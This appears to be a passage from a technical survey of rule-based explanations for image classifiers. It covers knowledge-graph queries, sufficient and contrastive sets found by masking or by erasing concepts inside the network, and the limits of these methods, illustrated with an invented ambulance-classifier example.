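For class 2, the queries do not include a metal sphere, and the network evidently did not rely on one. It correctly classified 736 of the 750 class 2 test images, even though the sphere was often rubber. The queries are vague partly because 511 of the 1,247 images they are based on came from class 1. The network could only assign images to one of three classes, and it put most of the class 1 scenes without a grey cube into class 2.

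For class 3, the search recovered the true rule. Two images match the rule but were labelled class 1 by the network, and both contain a large grey cube. The best rule without exceptions lists five objects and covers only 42% of the images labelled class 3, so the auditor learns more from the true rule, even with its two exceptions.

### Several queries can fit the same images

In the four small scenes, "a large grey object" fits the answers as well as "a large grey cube" does. Only another scene, such as one with a large grey cylinder and no cube, could show which is right.

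The same ambiguity appears in the results for CLEVR-Hans3. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2022) applied an earlier method from the same group to a network with about the same accuracy, using 100 selected images. The highest-recall rule for class 1 was "a large grey object and a large cylinder", which did not require a cube and could be satisfied by a single large grey cylinder.

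To find out how many described images the method needs, Dervakos and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with the true classes. They recovered all three class rules with 600 images, and also with a carefully chosen set of 43. The most useful images had similar descriptions but different classes, like scenes A, B and C.

They also compared their method with two programs that find rules in ordinary tables. Fidelity is the share of images on which the rules and the network agree.

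| Method | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-graph queries | 85% | 4 |
| Skope-Rules | 77% | 20 |
| RuleMatrix | 58% | 42 |

The table used here recorded which properties belong to which object by giving each object its own group of columns. But the objects in a scene have no natural order, so a large grey cube can be the first object in one row and the seventh in another. A program that works on the table therefore needs a separate rule for each position, whereas the query can refer to some object y without specifying its position.

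Richer descriptions make it more likely that some query fits by chance. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help when the number of possible queries can be infinite, so Liartis and colleagues suggest testing the rules on new images. A related study by Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, shows why this is needed. They searched for logical descriptions of what activates individual neurons in networks that classify crop photographs. When they tested 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a visual property on new images, only 27.4% were confirmed. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones.

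### From shapes to photographs

An ontology and relations between objects are more useful for photographs. Dervakos and colleagues used 100 photographs, whose descriptions they had corrected by hand, to explain networks that recognise animals. For one network, they found the rule that an animal wearing something man-made is labelled "domestic". This rule covers both a dog with a collar and a cat with a bow tie, and its recall was higher than that of "animal AND collar". A flat table with columns for "animal" and "collar" couldn't show that the animal is wearing the collar.

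The descriptions can also mislead. Another rule linked a nose, an ear and a plant to wild animals. Dervakos and colleagues suspect that this rule came from the annotations, because the annotators had marked noses and ears in only some photographs.

Liartis and colleagues tried their method on a network that recognises types of scene, using 273 photographs that the network had labelled "desert road" or "desert sand". The exact merge produced queries too large to trim, so they used the one-to-one matching, without the guarantee. The best query for "desert road" was "an animal", with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. The best query for "desert sand" combined a road with a man-made device (a category that includes vehicles), with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.56. Saliency maps for several photographs agreed with the queries. Liartis and colleagues suspect that some training photographs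 had the wrong labels. A mix-up in the list that matches the network's output numbers to class names could also produce these queries.

These queries have no NOT, so they can't express "light AND NOT sky" or an XOR. This also hurt the method on handwritten digits, where the best correct rule for the digit 1 covered only two of the 30 images labelled 1, since other digits can contain the same lines. Liartis and colleagues expect that adding NOT while keeping their guarantees would be hard. NOT also calls for caution, partly because a graph, like SECA's table, may omit a sky that is in the image. The queries can't count either, because two variables can stand for the same object, so "two flashing lights" would match a picture with one.

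*GLARE* (2026) lets people ask about an image classifier in ordinary language, so the auditor could type the ambulance question as it stands. It answers from rules that list the important combinations of objects for each class, joined by OR, and shows images as evidence. The answer can be no better than those rules.

For that question, it is a particular problem that the merged query keeps everything the images share. If every photograph labelled "ambulance" shows a flashing light under a blue sky, the query will include the sky even if the classifier ignores it. Removing the sky from the query, as Liartis and colleagues did with the colour grey, would help only if the collection also contained flashing lights under other skies, as the CLEVR-Hans3 test set contained large cubes in other colours.

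## Birds and scenes: which parts of an image are enough

If every photograph of a flashing light also shows a blue sky, the auditor can hide the sky and run the classifier again. If the label changes, hiding the sky caused the change. SECA and the graph queries are only observational, so they can't establish causation.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) used this idea to find out how little of an image a classifier needs. They divided each image into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and hid all but a few. The visible patches counted as enough if the image's class still got at least 90% of its original score and no smaller group of those patches passed the same test. Such a group is a sufficient set, but in a weaker sense than Canizales and colleagues define, because the search hides all the other patches at once and doesn't check what happens when only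 some are hidden.

Forty-nine patches form about 560 trillion combinations, too many to test one by one. Shitole and colleagues therefore used beam search, which adds one patch at a time and keeps only a few of the highest-scoring combinations at each step. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is NP-complete, so probably no method can always find it quickly.

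For 80% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, they found a set of ten or fewer patches, at most about a fifth of the image, that were enough for a VGG network, an older convolutional design. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS saliency maps chose the patches, this was true for about 50% of the images. Many images had several quite different sets, so the network's behaviour on one image can look like an OR of several ANDs.

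In one example, the network labelled an image of a seashore "shopping cart" because a fence on the shore looks like a cart. The fence and its reflection together gave "shopping cart" a score above 83%, but the fence alone gave it 52%.

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether this information helps people. Participants guessed which of two partly hidden images would get the higher score. Those who saw sufficient sets, along with the scores of smaller combinations, got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. Those who saw the sufficient sets without those scores did significantly worse. Participants who saw saliency maps averaged 5.3 or 5.4, barely better than chance.

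### From regions to named parts

Patches have no names, so sets from different images are hard to compare. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) replaces patches with named parts. People first label the parts in 15% of the images of each class. For birds, the labels are head, wings, tail, beak, eye, foot, chest and background.

The program SLIC then divides each of the other images into regions by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. To label these regions, the method finds a similar labelled image, for example one where the bird faces the same way. Another program, Hyperpixel Flow, matches the centre of each region to a point in the labelled image, and the region takes the label at that point. Hyperpixel Flow compares features from several layers of a neural network and favours matches that imply a similar shift in the bird's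 position between the two images.

Finally, beam search looks for sets of regions that are sufficient when everything else is blurred, again with a threshold of 90%. Replacing the regions with their names turns each set into a conjunction, such as "head AND wing AND beak".

Rathore and Tadepalli checked the names on 158 ImageNet classes that had correct part labels. On average, 84% of the regions got the right name. If errors are independent, a set of three regions will have all its names right only about 60% of the time. A name can also cover more than was visible, since a set that includes just one region of the head is recorded as "head".

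### Choosing a short list

A class with hundreds of images can have thousands of sufficient sets. To summarise them, Rathore and Tadepalli look for a short list of conjunctions that covers every image. An image is covered if at least one of its own sufficient sets is on the list. Finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the conjunction that covers the most images not yet covered.

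Here is an invented example with six images of one species:

| Conjunction | Images where it is a sufficient set |
|---|---|
| Head AND wing AND beak | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Head AND tail | 1, 2, 5 |
| Wing AND tail | 3, 4, 6 |

The algorithm starts with "head AND wing AND beak", which covers four images and leaves images 5 and 6. "Head AND tail" and "wing AND tail" each cover one of these, so the algorithm adds both, and the final list has three conjunctions. But the last two would have covered all six images by themselves.

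The extra length does little harm, but a list can also omit a combination that is sufficient in most of the images, which is a problem for an auditor. The shortest list here leaves out "head AND wing AND beak", although these parts are sufficient in four of the six images. Anyone with a particular query should search the full collection of sufficient sets instead.

Even then, the auditor has to count larger sets that include the same concepts. In an example from Rathore and Tadepalli, "head AND body" might cover 19% of images, while the relation "head above body" covers 54%. The relation also applies to sets such as "head AND body AND tail", which the list treats as separate conjunctions. Likewise, to find how often a flashing light and a sky are needed together, the auditor would have to include sets such as "light AND sky AND stripe".

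### How much the lists cover

Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Beyond Local Explanations*, raised the threshold to 95% and tested the lists on new images. They used photographs of cars and birds, which SLIC divided into 60 regions each, and of scenes such as kitchens, in which people had already marked the objects. This table shows the average share of new images that the lists covered, for three networks:

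| Dataset | Possible labels | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 9 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 9 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| ADE20K (scenes) | 150 | 48.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |

For one car model, 17 conjunctions covered every image. Coverage varied much more between scene classes, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. The conjunction "background AND cabinet AND wall" covered 15% of the kitchen images used to build the list but only 3% of new kitchen images.

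High coverage means that the same conjunctions recur in new images. High coverage is easier to reach with few labels, because nine labels form only 511 combinations, while 150 labels form 551,300 triples alone. Coverage also depends at least partly on the network's accuracy. In the published charts for individual classes, the uncovered images are ones that the network misclassified.

Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli contrast their method with LIME and Anchors, which approximate a classifier's behaviour around a single image, and with SECA, which measures association. But they compare results across networks, not across explanation methods. They also didn't check whether their lists would recover a combination planted in the training data, a test Balayn and colleagues ran on SECA.

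### One list for several classes

The conjunction "head AND wing AND beak" could appear on the lists of dozens of bird species, because they all have these parts. The network may distinguish two species by beak shape, but the conjunction only contains the word "beak".

In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) tried to reduce this overlap between classes. They first look for every sufficient set in an image, which they call a complete explanation. Their beam search starts with a fully blurred image and uncovers one object at a time. It saves any combination that reaches 95% of the original score and extends the best three of the rest. At the end, it deletes any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.

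The search is guaranteed to find every sufficient set only if it keeps enough combinations at each step and uncovering more objects never lowers the score. The results suggest that the score sometimes falls. For a vision transformer on scenes, a single sufficient set scored on average 103% of the whole image's score. Vasu and colleagues explain that some objects count as evidence for another class, so hiding them raises the score. The absence of these objects affects the decision, but the conjunctions can't include NOT, so if a classifier followed "light AND NOT sky", the search would report only "light".

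The next step is to build an ordered list for all classes. In each round, the algorithm chooses the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes about the classifier's labels, and breaks ties by the number of new images covered. An invented list might look like this:

1. Bed → bedroom
2. Stove → kitchen
3. Wall AND sofa → living room
4. Anything else → street

The first line that fits an image determines its class. "Wall AND sofa" therefore applies only to images that fit neither "bed" nor "stove", so the order of the lines partly acts as a NOT.

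Vasu and colleagues tested these lists on the ten most common types of scene in ADE20K and on Pascal-Parts, a set of photographs with labelled object parts. On scenes, the lists matched the classifier's label for 73.5% of new images with VGG-19 and 75.7% with the vision transformer. On Pascal-Parts, the figures were 50.3% and 53.5%, perhaps because many of its classes have the same parts.

They say that the 75.7% result for the transformer on scenes explains about 85% of its behaviour, given that the transformer is about 90% accurate. They seem to have divided 75.7% by that accuracy. But if 75.7% already measures agreement with the classifier, as they state, there is no reason to divide it, and about a quarter of the decisions remain unexplained.

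Lists for single classes did better. With 20 conjunctions, coverage of new "street" and "bedroom" images reached about 85%. The main entries for bedrooms were:

| Conjunction | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall AND bed | 25% |
| Wall AND background | 7% |
| Wall AND sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall AND floor AND bed | 3% |

In ordinary logic, "bed OR (wall AND bed)" means the same as "bed". Here, "wall AND bed" adds information because it covers the quarter of bedroom images in which the bed alone was not enough. In those images, the score stayed below 95% with only the bed visible and reached 95% once the wall was uncovered too.

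### A sufficient pair may only add up

The difference may be tiny, since a bed that preserves 94% of the score fails the test. Even a large difference doesn't prove an interaction.

We can treat the rates of the two invented ambulance classifiers from the two-by-two example as scores for one picture with a light and a blue sky. In the combining classifier, the light alone preserves 0.30 of the full score of 0.90, or 33%. In the adding classifier, it preserves 0.60 of 0.80, or 75%. The sky alone preserves less in both. With a threshold of 90%, both classifiers therefore get the same explanation, "light AND sky", although only the combining classifier has an interaction. With a threshold of 70%, the explanation for the adding classifier changes to "light".

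The scores of the smaller combinations distinguish the two. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used such scores to compare 13 networks on 5,000 images. For each image, they counted the combinations within its sufficient sets that preserved at least half of the original score. VGG19 averaged 330 and Swin-T, a transformer, averaged 7,268. Their sufficient sets were similar in size, averaging 7.2 and 8.0 patches.

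Removing a patch from a sufficient set therefore tends to lower Swin-T's score gradually, as in a sum, whereas VGG19 behaves more like a logical AND. Jiang and colleagues call networks like Swin-T "compositional" because they build up a decision from many parts, but such networks are closer to the adding classifier in the ambulance example than to the combining one.

A set of visible parts can also pass a threshold test even though it changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a whole picture scores 0.50 for "ambulance", and the visible parts score 0.46 for "ambulance" and 0.54 for "van". The parts keep more than 90% of the original score, so they pass a 90% test, but the classifier would now answer "van". Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) make this objection in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* and instead require the visible pixels to produce the original label. They applied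 this test to 15 classifiers, and the average size of a sufficient set ranged from 5% to 25% of the image. However, their test can accept a set that produces the original label with very low confidence.

### Crossword puzzles and missing tumours

All these methods give the classifier pictures unlike any in its training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 network increasingly labelled them "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Once a quarter of the image was hidden, the network's wrong labels were mostly unrelated to the original subject. They also computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours, and these explanations agreed barely more than random ones would.

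*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy when the researchers blacked out other parts of it and left the tumour visible.

The tumour should have been enough, but a search for sufficient sets would have rejected it and added more of the brain until the score recovered. Masking can thus create a false AND. It can also have the opposite effect if it pushes the network towards the class under study, so almost any part of a scan might seem to be enough for the class "healthy".

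Shitole and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets when they blurred parts of an image instead of covering them with black squares. They suggest that the squares' hard edges had been lowering the scores. But blurring also leaves some information behind, which could produce the same result. In the bedroom list, a wall alone was enough in 4% of images. The network may recognise some bedrooms by their walls, or it may still have been able to detect the blurred bed.

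Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by using vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, so the hidden patches can be left out. They also found that training a convolutional network with half of the patches hidden helps, but this produces a different network from the one the auditor wants to explain.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adjust its output scores *z* to *Wz + b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that the answers for masked images match those for the full images as closely as possible. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, the adjustment is the same for every image with a similar share hidden, so it can correct a general drift towards "healthy" but can't account for whether a particular mask covered the tumour.

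*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids masks by using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the computer can draw any bird without its beak. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are familiar to the network. Any group of parts that only one species has is enough to identify that species, so the correct sufficient sets are known in advance. Hesse and colleagues still scored the importance of parts one at a time. They thought it "not yet sensible" to evaluate explanations beyond individual concepts, because most methods gave each feature its own score. The same birds could test whether beam search finds the right combinations.

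### Hiding a blue sky

For the ambulance query, the auditor would first need labels for flashing lights and skies. The Stanford Cars labels include doors, wheels and headlights, but not flashing lights, and everything outside the car is "background". After labelling lights and skies in some of the photographs, the auditor could search for sufficient sets in each of those that the classifier classifies as an ambulance, and count the sets that contain both.

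The method needs fewer pictures than a statistical test because it creates the missing combinations itself. It also uses only images with the label in question. With the frequencies used earlier, 2% of all photographs show a flashing light under a blue sky, but such photographs make up about 14% of those the combining classifier labels "ambulance".

The colour is harder to test because it is an attribute of the sky, not a separate part of the image. Hiding the sky removes its colour, its brightness and the outline of the roof against it. Labelling the region "blue sky" doesn't help, since the search would still hide the whole region. Blurring the sky leaves it blue, so if the classifier's decision depends on both a light and something blue above it, the search could return the light alone as enough.

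Filling the sky with black would remove the blue, but it might also make the photograph look like it was taken at night. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "enough": the label stays the same with one fixed filling, with most fillings drawn from some distribution, or with every filling in a given range. If the auditor wants to know whether the classifier recognises ambulances in ordinary weather, skies from other photographs are probably the best filling. To test the colour alone, the auditor would have to change only the sky's colour, or erase "blue" from the network's internal representation of the picture.

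## Erasing sets of concepts inside the network

Canizales and colleagues edit the numbers that the classifier computes from a photograph, rather than hiding parts of the photograph. This lets them remove any combination of concepts and search for the smallest sets that keep or change the label.

They treat a classifier as an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, followed by a head, which turns the embedding into a label. In the networks they studied, the head is essentially the last layer. They erase concepts from the embedding before it reaches the head.

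### Concept vectors from captions

To erase "sky", Canizales and colleagues need to know which direction in the embedding represents it. They get this direction from text using CLIP, whereas TCAV learns it from example pictures. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Canizales and colleagues put a word into dozens of caption templates, such as "a photo of a" and "a sketch of the", run the captions through the text encoder and average the results to get the word's concept vector. The text encoder also accepts phrases such as "flashing light".

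In CLIP, pictures and captions occupy separate regions of the embedding space. To align them, Canizales and colleagues subtract the average picture embedding from every picture embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding. A concept's strength in a picture is then the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the concept's vector. It can be positive or negative, and zero means roughly average for the dataset. Setting the strength of "sky" to zero therefore makes the embedding neutral with respect to sky, whereas a mask would turn the sky black.

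Because the classifier's embeddings differ from CLIP's, Canizales and colleagues fit a linear map from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's and another one back. They map the embedding to CLIP's space, erase the concepts there, map the result back and pass it to the classifier's head.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues designed one erasure procedure themselves, called Ortho. It looks for the embedding closest to the original in which the erased concepts have a score of zero and all other concepts keep their scores. The solution is

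r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

where *z* is the original embedding and *r* the edited one. The columns of *C* are the concept vectors, so Cᵀz lists the current scores. The target scores *t* are zero for erased concepts and unchanged for the rest. G = CᵀC records how much the concept vectors overlap, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when some vectors are combinations of others.

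For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, the vector for "light" is (1, 0), the vector for "sky" is (0.6, 0.8), and a picture's embedding is (1, 0.5). Both concepts have a score of 1. The simplest way to erase "sky" is to subtract the part of the embedding that lies along its vector, which leaves (0.4, −0.3). The score for "sky" is now 0, but the score for "light" has dropped to 0.4 because the two vectors overlap. Ortho gives (1, −0.75), which lowers the score for "sky" to 0 and keeps the score for "light" at 1.

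To do this, Ortho has to move the embedding a distance of 1.25 instead of 1. If the cosine between the two vectors were 0.9, the highest value that Canizales and colleagues allow in their vocabulary, the distance would be about 2.3. The more two concepts overlap, the less the edited embedding resembles the embeddings the head was trained on.

The second procedure comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024). SpLiCE approximates the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights. To erase a concept, Canizales and colleagues drop its term and add up the rest. Even when no concept is erased, the sum leaves out some of the information in the original embedding. With VGG19, this loss alone often changed the label, so they did not use SpLiCE for that network.

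The third procedure, LEACE, learns from examples with and without the concept. It removes the direction in which the embeddings vary with the concept, so that both groups have the same average embedding. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can then detect the concept better than one that always gives the same answer.

That guarantee holds for the whole collection of pictures, but it can fail within a subset if the embedding encodes a combination of concepts. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 when the light and the sky are both present or both absent, and −1 otherwise. If all four kinds of picture are equally common, this number averages 0 both with and without a sky, so LEACE doesn't change it. But among pictures with a light, the number is still 1 if there is a sky and −1 if there isn't. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes LEACE's global guarantee from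 a stricter one that holds within each group of the classification task.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Keeping a sufficient set preserves the label, and erasing a contrastive set changes it. For a picture with a light and a sky, AND and OR give opposite results:

| Rule for "ambulance" | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Light AND sky | {light, sky} | {light}, {sky} |
| Light OR sky | {light}, {sky} | {light, sky} |

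This is an example of a general duality, which *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established for explanations of this kind. Every sufficient set shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. The sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one concept from each contrastive set. The contrastive sets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

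*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a concept therefore appears in some sufficient set exactly when it appears in some contrastive set. An auditor who only wants to know whether the sky plays any part in the decision can check either list, provided it is complete.

Canizales and colleagues use the duality to search for both kinds of set at the same time. The search proposes a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets found so far, keeps only those concepts and checks the label. If the label stays the same, the search removes unnecessary concepts from the proposal until it has a sufficient set. If the label changes, the erased concepts include a contrastive set, and the search shrinks them in the same way. Here is how it would go for a picture with a light, a sky and a red cross, and the rule "light AND (sky OR cross)":

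| Round | Concepts kept | Label | Set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Changes | Contrastive: {sky, cross} |
| 2 | Sky | Changes | Contrastive: {light} |
| 3 | Light, sky | Stays | Sufficient: {light, sky} |
| 4 | Light, cross | Stays | Sufficient: {light, cross} |

After round 4, there are no new hitting sets to propose, so both lists are complete. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, the lists can still be far too long to complete, so Canizales and colleagues stopped after 250 rounds per picture.

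They also ran a search that tries every concept on its own and every pair of concepts, and another that checks whether the sets found for each picture work for the other pictures too.

### The monotonicity assumption

A set of concepts is sufficient if the label stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts, checking a single pair would take 2²⁹⁸ tests. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one test by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. They erase all the other concepts at once, and if the label doesn't change, they conclude that it wouldn't change if only some of them were erased.

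XOR breaks this assumption. Suppose a classifier answers "ambulance" when exactly one of the two concepts is present, and "van" otherwise. For a picture with both concepts, the original label is "van":

| Concepts left | Label |
|---|---|
| Light and sky | Van |
| Light | Ambulance |
| Sky | Ambulance |
| Neither | Van |

The quick check tests the empty set by erasing both concepts. The label is still "van", so the check counts the empty set as sufficient, which would mean that neither concept matters. But erasing only the sky changes the label, and the true sufficient set is {light, sky}. The hitting-set search starts with the empty set, so it would stop there and not find that the light and the sky are each contrastive.

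Canizales and colleagues would have excluded such a picture from their experiments, because they used only pictures whose label changed when they erased the whole vocabulary. This filter prevents this particular wrong answer, but it also removes the pictures that would reveal an XOR of this kind.

They prove that the quick check is always right for contrastive sets. A contrastive set is minimal, so erasing only part of it never changes the label, and only the erasure of the whole set needs testing. However, when the hitting-set search shrinks a set, it only tries removing one concept at a time, which doesn't guarantee minimality without the assumption. Suppose a classifier computes the three-way XOR of light, sky and cross, and all three are present. Erasing one concept changes the label, erasing two restores it, and erasing three changes it again. The search would erase all three, find that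 putting any one back restores the original label, and report {light, sky, cross} as contrastive, although each concept is contrastive alone. It would then accept each concept as sufficient by itself, so the auditor would see exactly the sets that an OR produces. The search that tries single concepts first would get the contrastive sets right.

To see how often the assumption holds, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most common sets for each of ten groups of pictures. For each set, they chose five pictures and restored up to ten random concepts, one by one. For sufficient sets, the label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the group. They conclude that the assumption holds for the great majority of combinations close to the ones they tested.

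That is a generous reading of the lower figures. For satellite images of rivers that one network mistook for cropland, restoring concepts changed the label from the original in nearly half of the checks. A set must also pass every check to be sufficient, so the share of reported sets that really are sufficient is probably lower than the share of checks passed. For these images, "enough when everything else is erased" would describe the sets more accurately than "sufficient".

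Even a truly sufficient set applies to only one picture. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) studies when parts of an input can guarantee its class in general. They can't guarantee it if a larger input contains the same parts but belongs to another class. For example, another photograph with a light and a sky might also show something that makes the classifier label it "van".

### With Ortho, the scores just add up

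Ortho subtracts a fixed correction for each erased concept, and the corrections add up. The map back to the classifier is linear, and so is the last layer. In a given picture, each concept therefore contributes a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever else has been erased. Canizales and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formulas.

Ortho therefore can't produce the two-way XOR above. If erasing the light and erasing the sky were each enough to change the label from "van" to "ambulance", erasing both would move the score further toward "ambulance". The violations that Canizales and colleagues measured, all with Ortho, must come from concepts that count against the original label. For example, suppose "ambulance" starts at −1 point relative to "van", the light adds 3, the red cross adds 2 and the blue sky subtracts 3. The total is 1, so the label is "ambulance".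 With only the light left, the total is 2, so the quick check accepts {light} as sufficient. But restoring the sky lowers the total to −1, which changes the label to "van". The true sufficient set is {light, cross}.

For multi-concept queries, the more important consequence is that the interaction between two concepts is always zero in the class scores. If Ortho finds that "light AND sky" is sufficient, the points from both concepts are needed to produce the label, as with the adding classifier in the two-by-two example when its threshold is high enough. Any real combining happens earlier, in the encoder, where this method doesn't intervene. The same is true of SpLiCE, because it also builds the edited embedding by adding concept vectors.

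### Cars, deer and satellite images

Canizales and colleagues tested ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP itself. CLIP needs no extra training to classify the pictures, because it can compare a picture's embedding with the embeddings of the class names. The pictures came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has ten classes of land seen from satellites. All the classifiers were more than 85% accurate.

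Canizales and colleagues built the vocabularies from about 13,000 common words in image captions. They removed near-duplicates, words without a clear meaning of their own and words too similar to the class names, which left 1,500. They then kept the words with the greatest average strength in the pictures, positive or negative: 150 for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet18. For CLIP, erasing all 150 words with any of the three procedures changed the label for at least 75% of RIVAL10 pictures. If they had chosen words by how common they are, they would have needed 650 to do the same.

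Each explanation covered one "behaviour", a group of pictures that the classifier treats alike, such as cars it recognises or deer it mistakes for cars. Each group had at most 700 pictures. These are some of the most common sets of concepts for cars that ResNet18 recognised. A plus or minus shows whether the concept's strength in the pictures was positive or negative.

| Erasure | Kind of set | Set | Share of pictures |
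|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | Sufficient | Flight (−) | 88% |
| Ortho | Sufficient | Taxi (+) | 86% |
| Ortho | Sufficient | Drive (+), pet (−) | 85% |
| LEACE | Contrastive | Wheel (+), barrier (−) | 89% |
| LEACE | Contrastive | Civic (+) | 88% |
| SpLiCE | Contrastive | Civic (+) | 47% |

For most behaviours, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every picture. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more pictures than larger sets, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary. When they randomly split a behaviour's pictures in half, the most common sets were mostly similar in both halves.

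As with the lists for birds and scenes, a picture counts as covered if at least one set matches. For the cars, one of the searches found an average of 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 contrastive sets per picture with Ortho. Full coverage is less impressive when each picture has so many possible matches.

The minus signs can express NOT, which the searches with hidden image parts could not. "Flight (−)" suggests that the network recognises cars partly by the absence of anything related to flying. But Bhalla and colleagues avoided negative concepts because most have no clear meaning. "Night" may be the opposite of "day", but "tiger" has no opposite, and even pairs like day and night don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. A negative strength also means only that the concept is weaker than average for the dataset, so "sky (−)" doesn't mean "no sky".

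With Ortho, the hitting-set search took five to ten minutes for 700 pictures. Trying all individual concepts and pairs took one and a half to two hours, and checking each set on all the other pictures took about five hours on average. LEACE requires a new calculation for every combination of concepts, so the hitting-set search with LEACE often exceeded the ten-hour limit, usually before finding any sufficient sets.

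### The erasure procedures disagree

Erasing "civic" changed the label of 88% of the cars with LEACE and 47% with SpLiCE. With Ortho, it changed the label of at most 19%, because no contrastive set applied to more cars than that. "Civic" probably refers to the Honda Civic, since "golf" and "continental" also appeared in sets for cars.

The gap most likely arises because the procedures erase different information. LEACE removes the direction that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Pictures that suggest a Honda Civic also tend to show wheels, roads and other cars, so removing that direction can also remove much of what makes a car recognisable. Ortho preserves the scores of the other 299 words, including "taxi" and "wagon", so the head can still recognise a car from those.

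The choice of procedure can therefore affect whether a concept looks necessary. If most flashing lights in the photographs appear under blue skies, LEACE may remove some of the information about the light when it erases the sky. A classifier that used only the light might then seem to need both. Ortho avoids this by holding the light's score fixed, but the more the two vectors overlap, the more unusual the embedding it passes to the head. The evidence that an ambulance classifier needs the sky is much stronger if it comes from both procedures than if it comes from only one.

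### Sausages at sea

Some of the sets make little sense. For ships, one of the five most widely applicable sets was "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". VGG19 recognised cropland in satellite images from "modest" alone in 96% of cases, and from "ghost" alone in 86%. Its prediction changed for about 15% of cats when LEACE erased "ambulance".

Canizales and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro which words were relevant to each class, and VGG19 had the lowest share of plausible sets. They suggest that the linear map may be the cause, and their checks support this. They measured how strongly pictures showed wings and horns, mapped the embeddings to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything, and measured again. For VGG19, the score for horns fell from 0.99 to 0.44 and the score for wings rose from 0.003 to 0.33. ResNet18's scores changed much less, from 0.77 to 0.65 for horns and from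 0.11 to 0.18 for wings. VGG19's embedding has 4,096 numbers and CLIP's has 512, so the mapping can lose a lot of information.

The presence of "sausage" needs another explanation, because that set comes from CLIP used as a classifier, whose embeddings are already in CLIP's space. It may reflect a real quirk of CLIP, for example if CLIP represents long, rounded hulls as slightly similar to sausages. Or, among 150 directions, "sausage" may just happen to point slightly more towards "ship" than towards the closest other class. In that case the set is calculated correctly, but the word is misleading. One could test this by adding random vectors to the vocabulary. If they appeared in the sets as often as "sausage" does, the auditor could learn little from the words in the sets. TCAV uses random pictures for a similar purpose, but Canizales and colleagues report no such control.

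They also attribute some odd pairs to words with two meanings. One set for ships combined "bay (+)" with "velvet (−)", and they suggest that "velvet (−)" rules out the sense of "bay" that means a horse. This is possible, but with hundreds of sets per picture, some pairs will fit an explanation like this by chance.

### Taking the sea out of the picture

To compare erasure inside the network with editing the photographs, Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the concepts in four contrastive sets. For example, they removed the sea and freight from pictures of ships, and the driver and parking area from pictures of cars. Erasing these pairs inside the network had changed the label, but the classifier still labeled 96% of the edited pictures correctly.

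The removed concepts still had positive strengths in the embeddings. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers them from context, for example inferring the sea from a ship on a white background. The vector for "sea" may also partly represent ships, because captions often mention the two together. Erasing "sea" would then remove some of the information about the ship.

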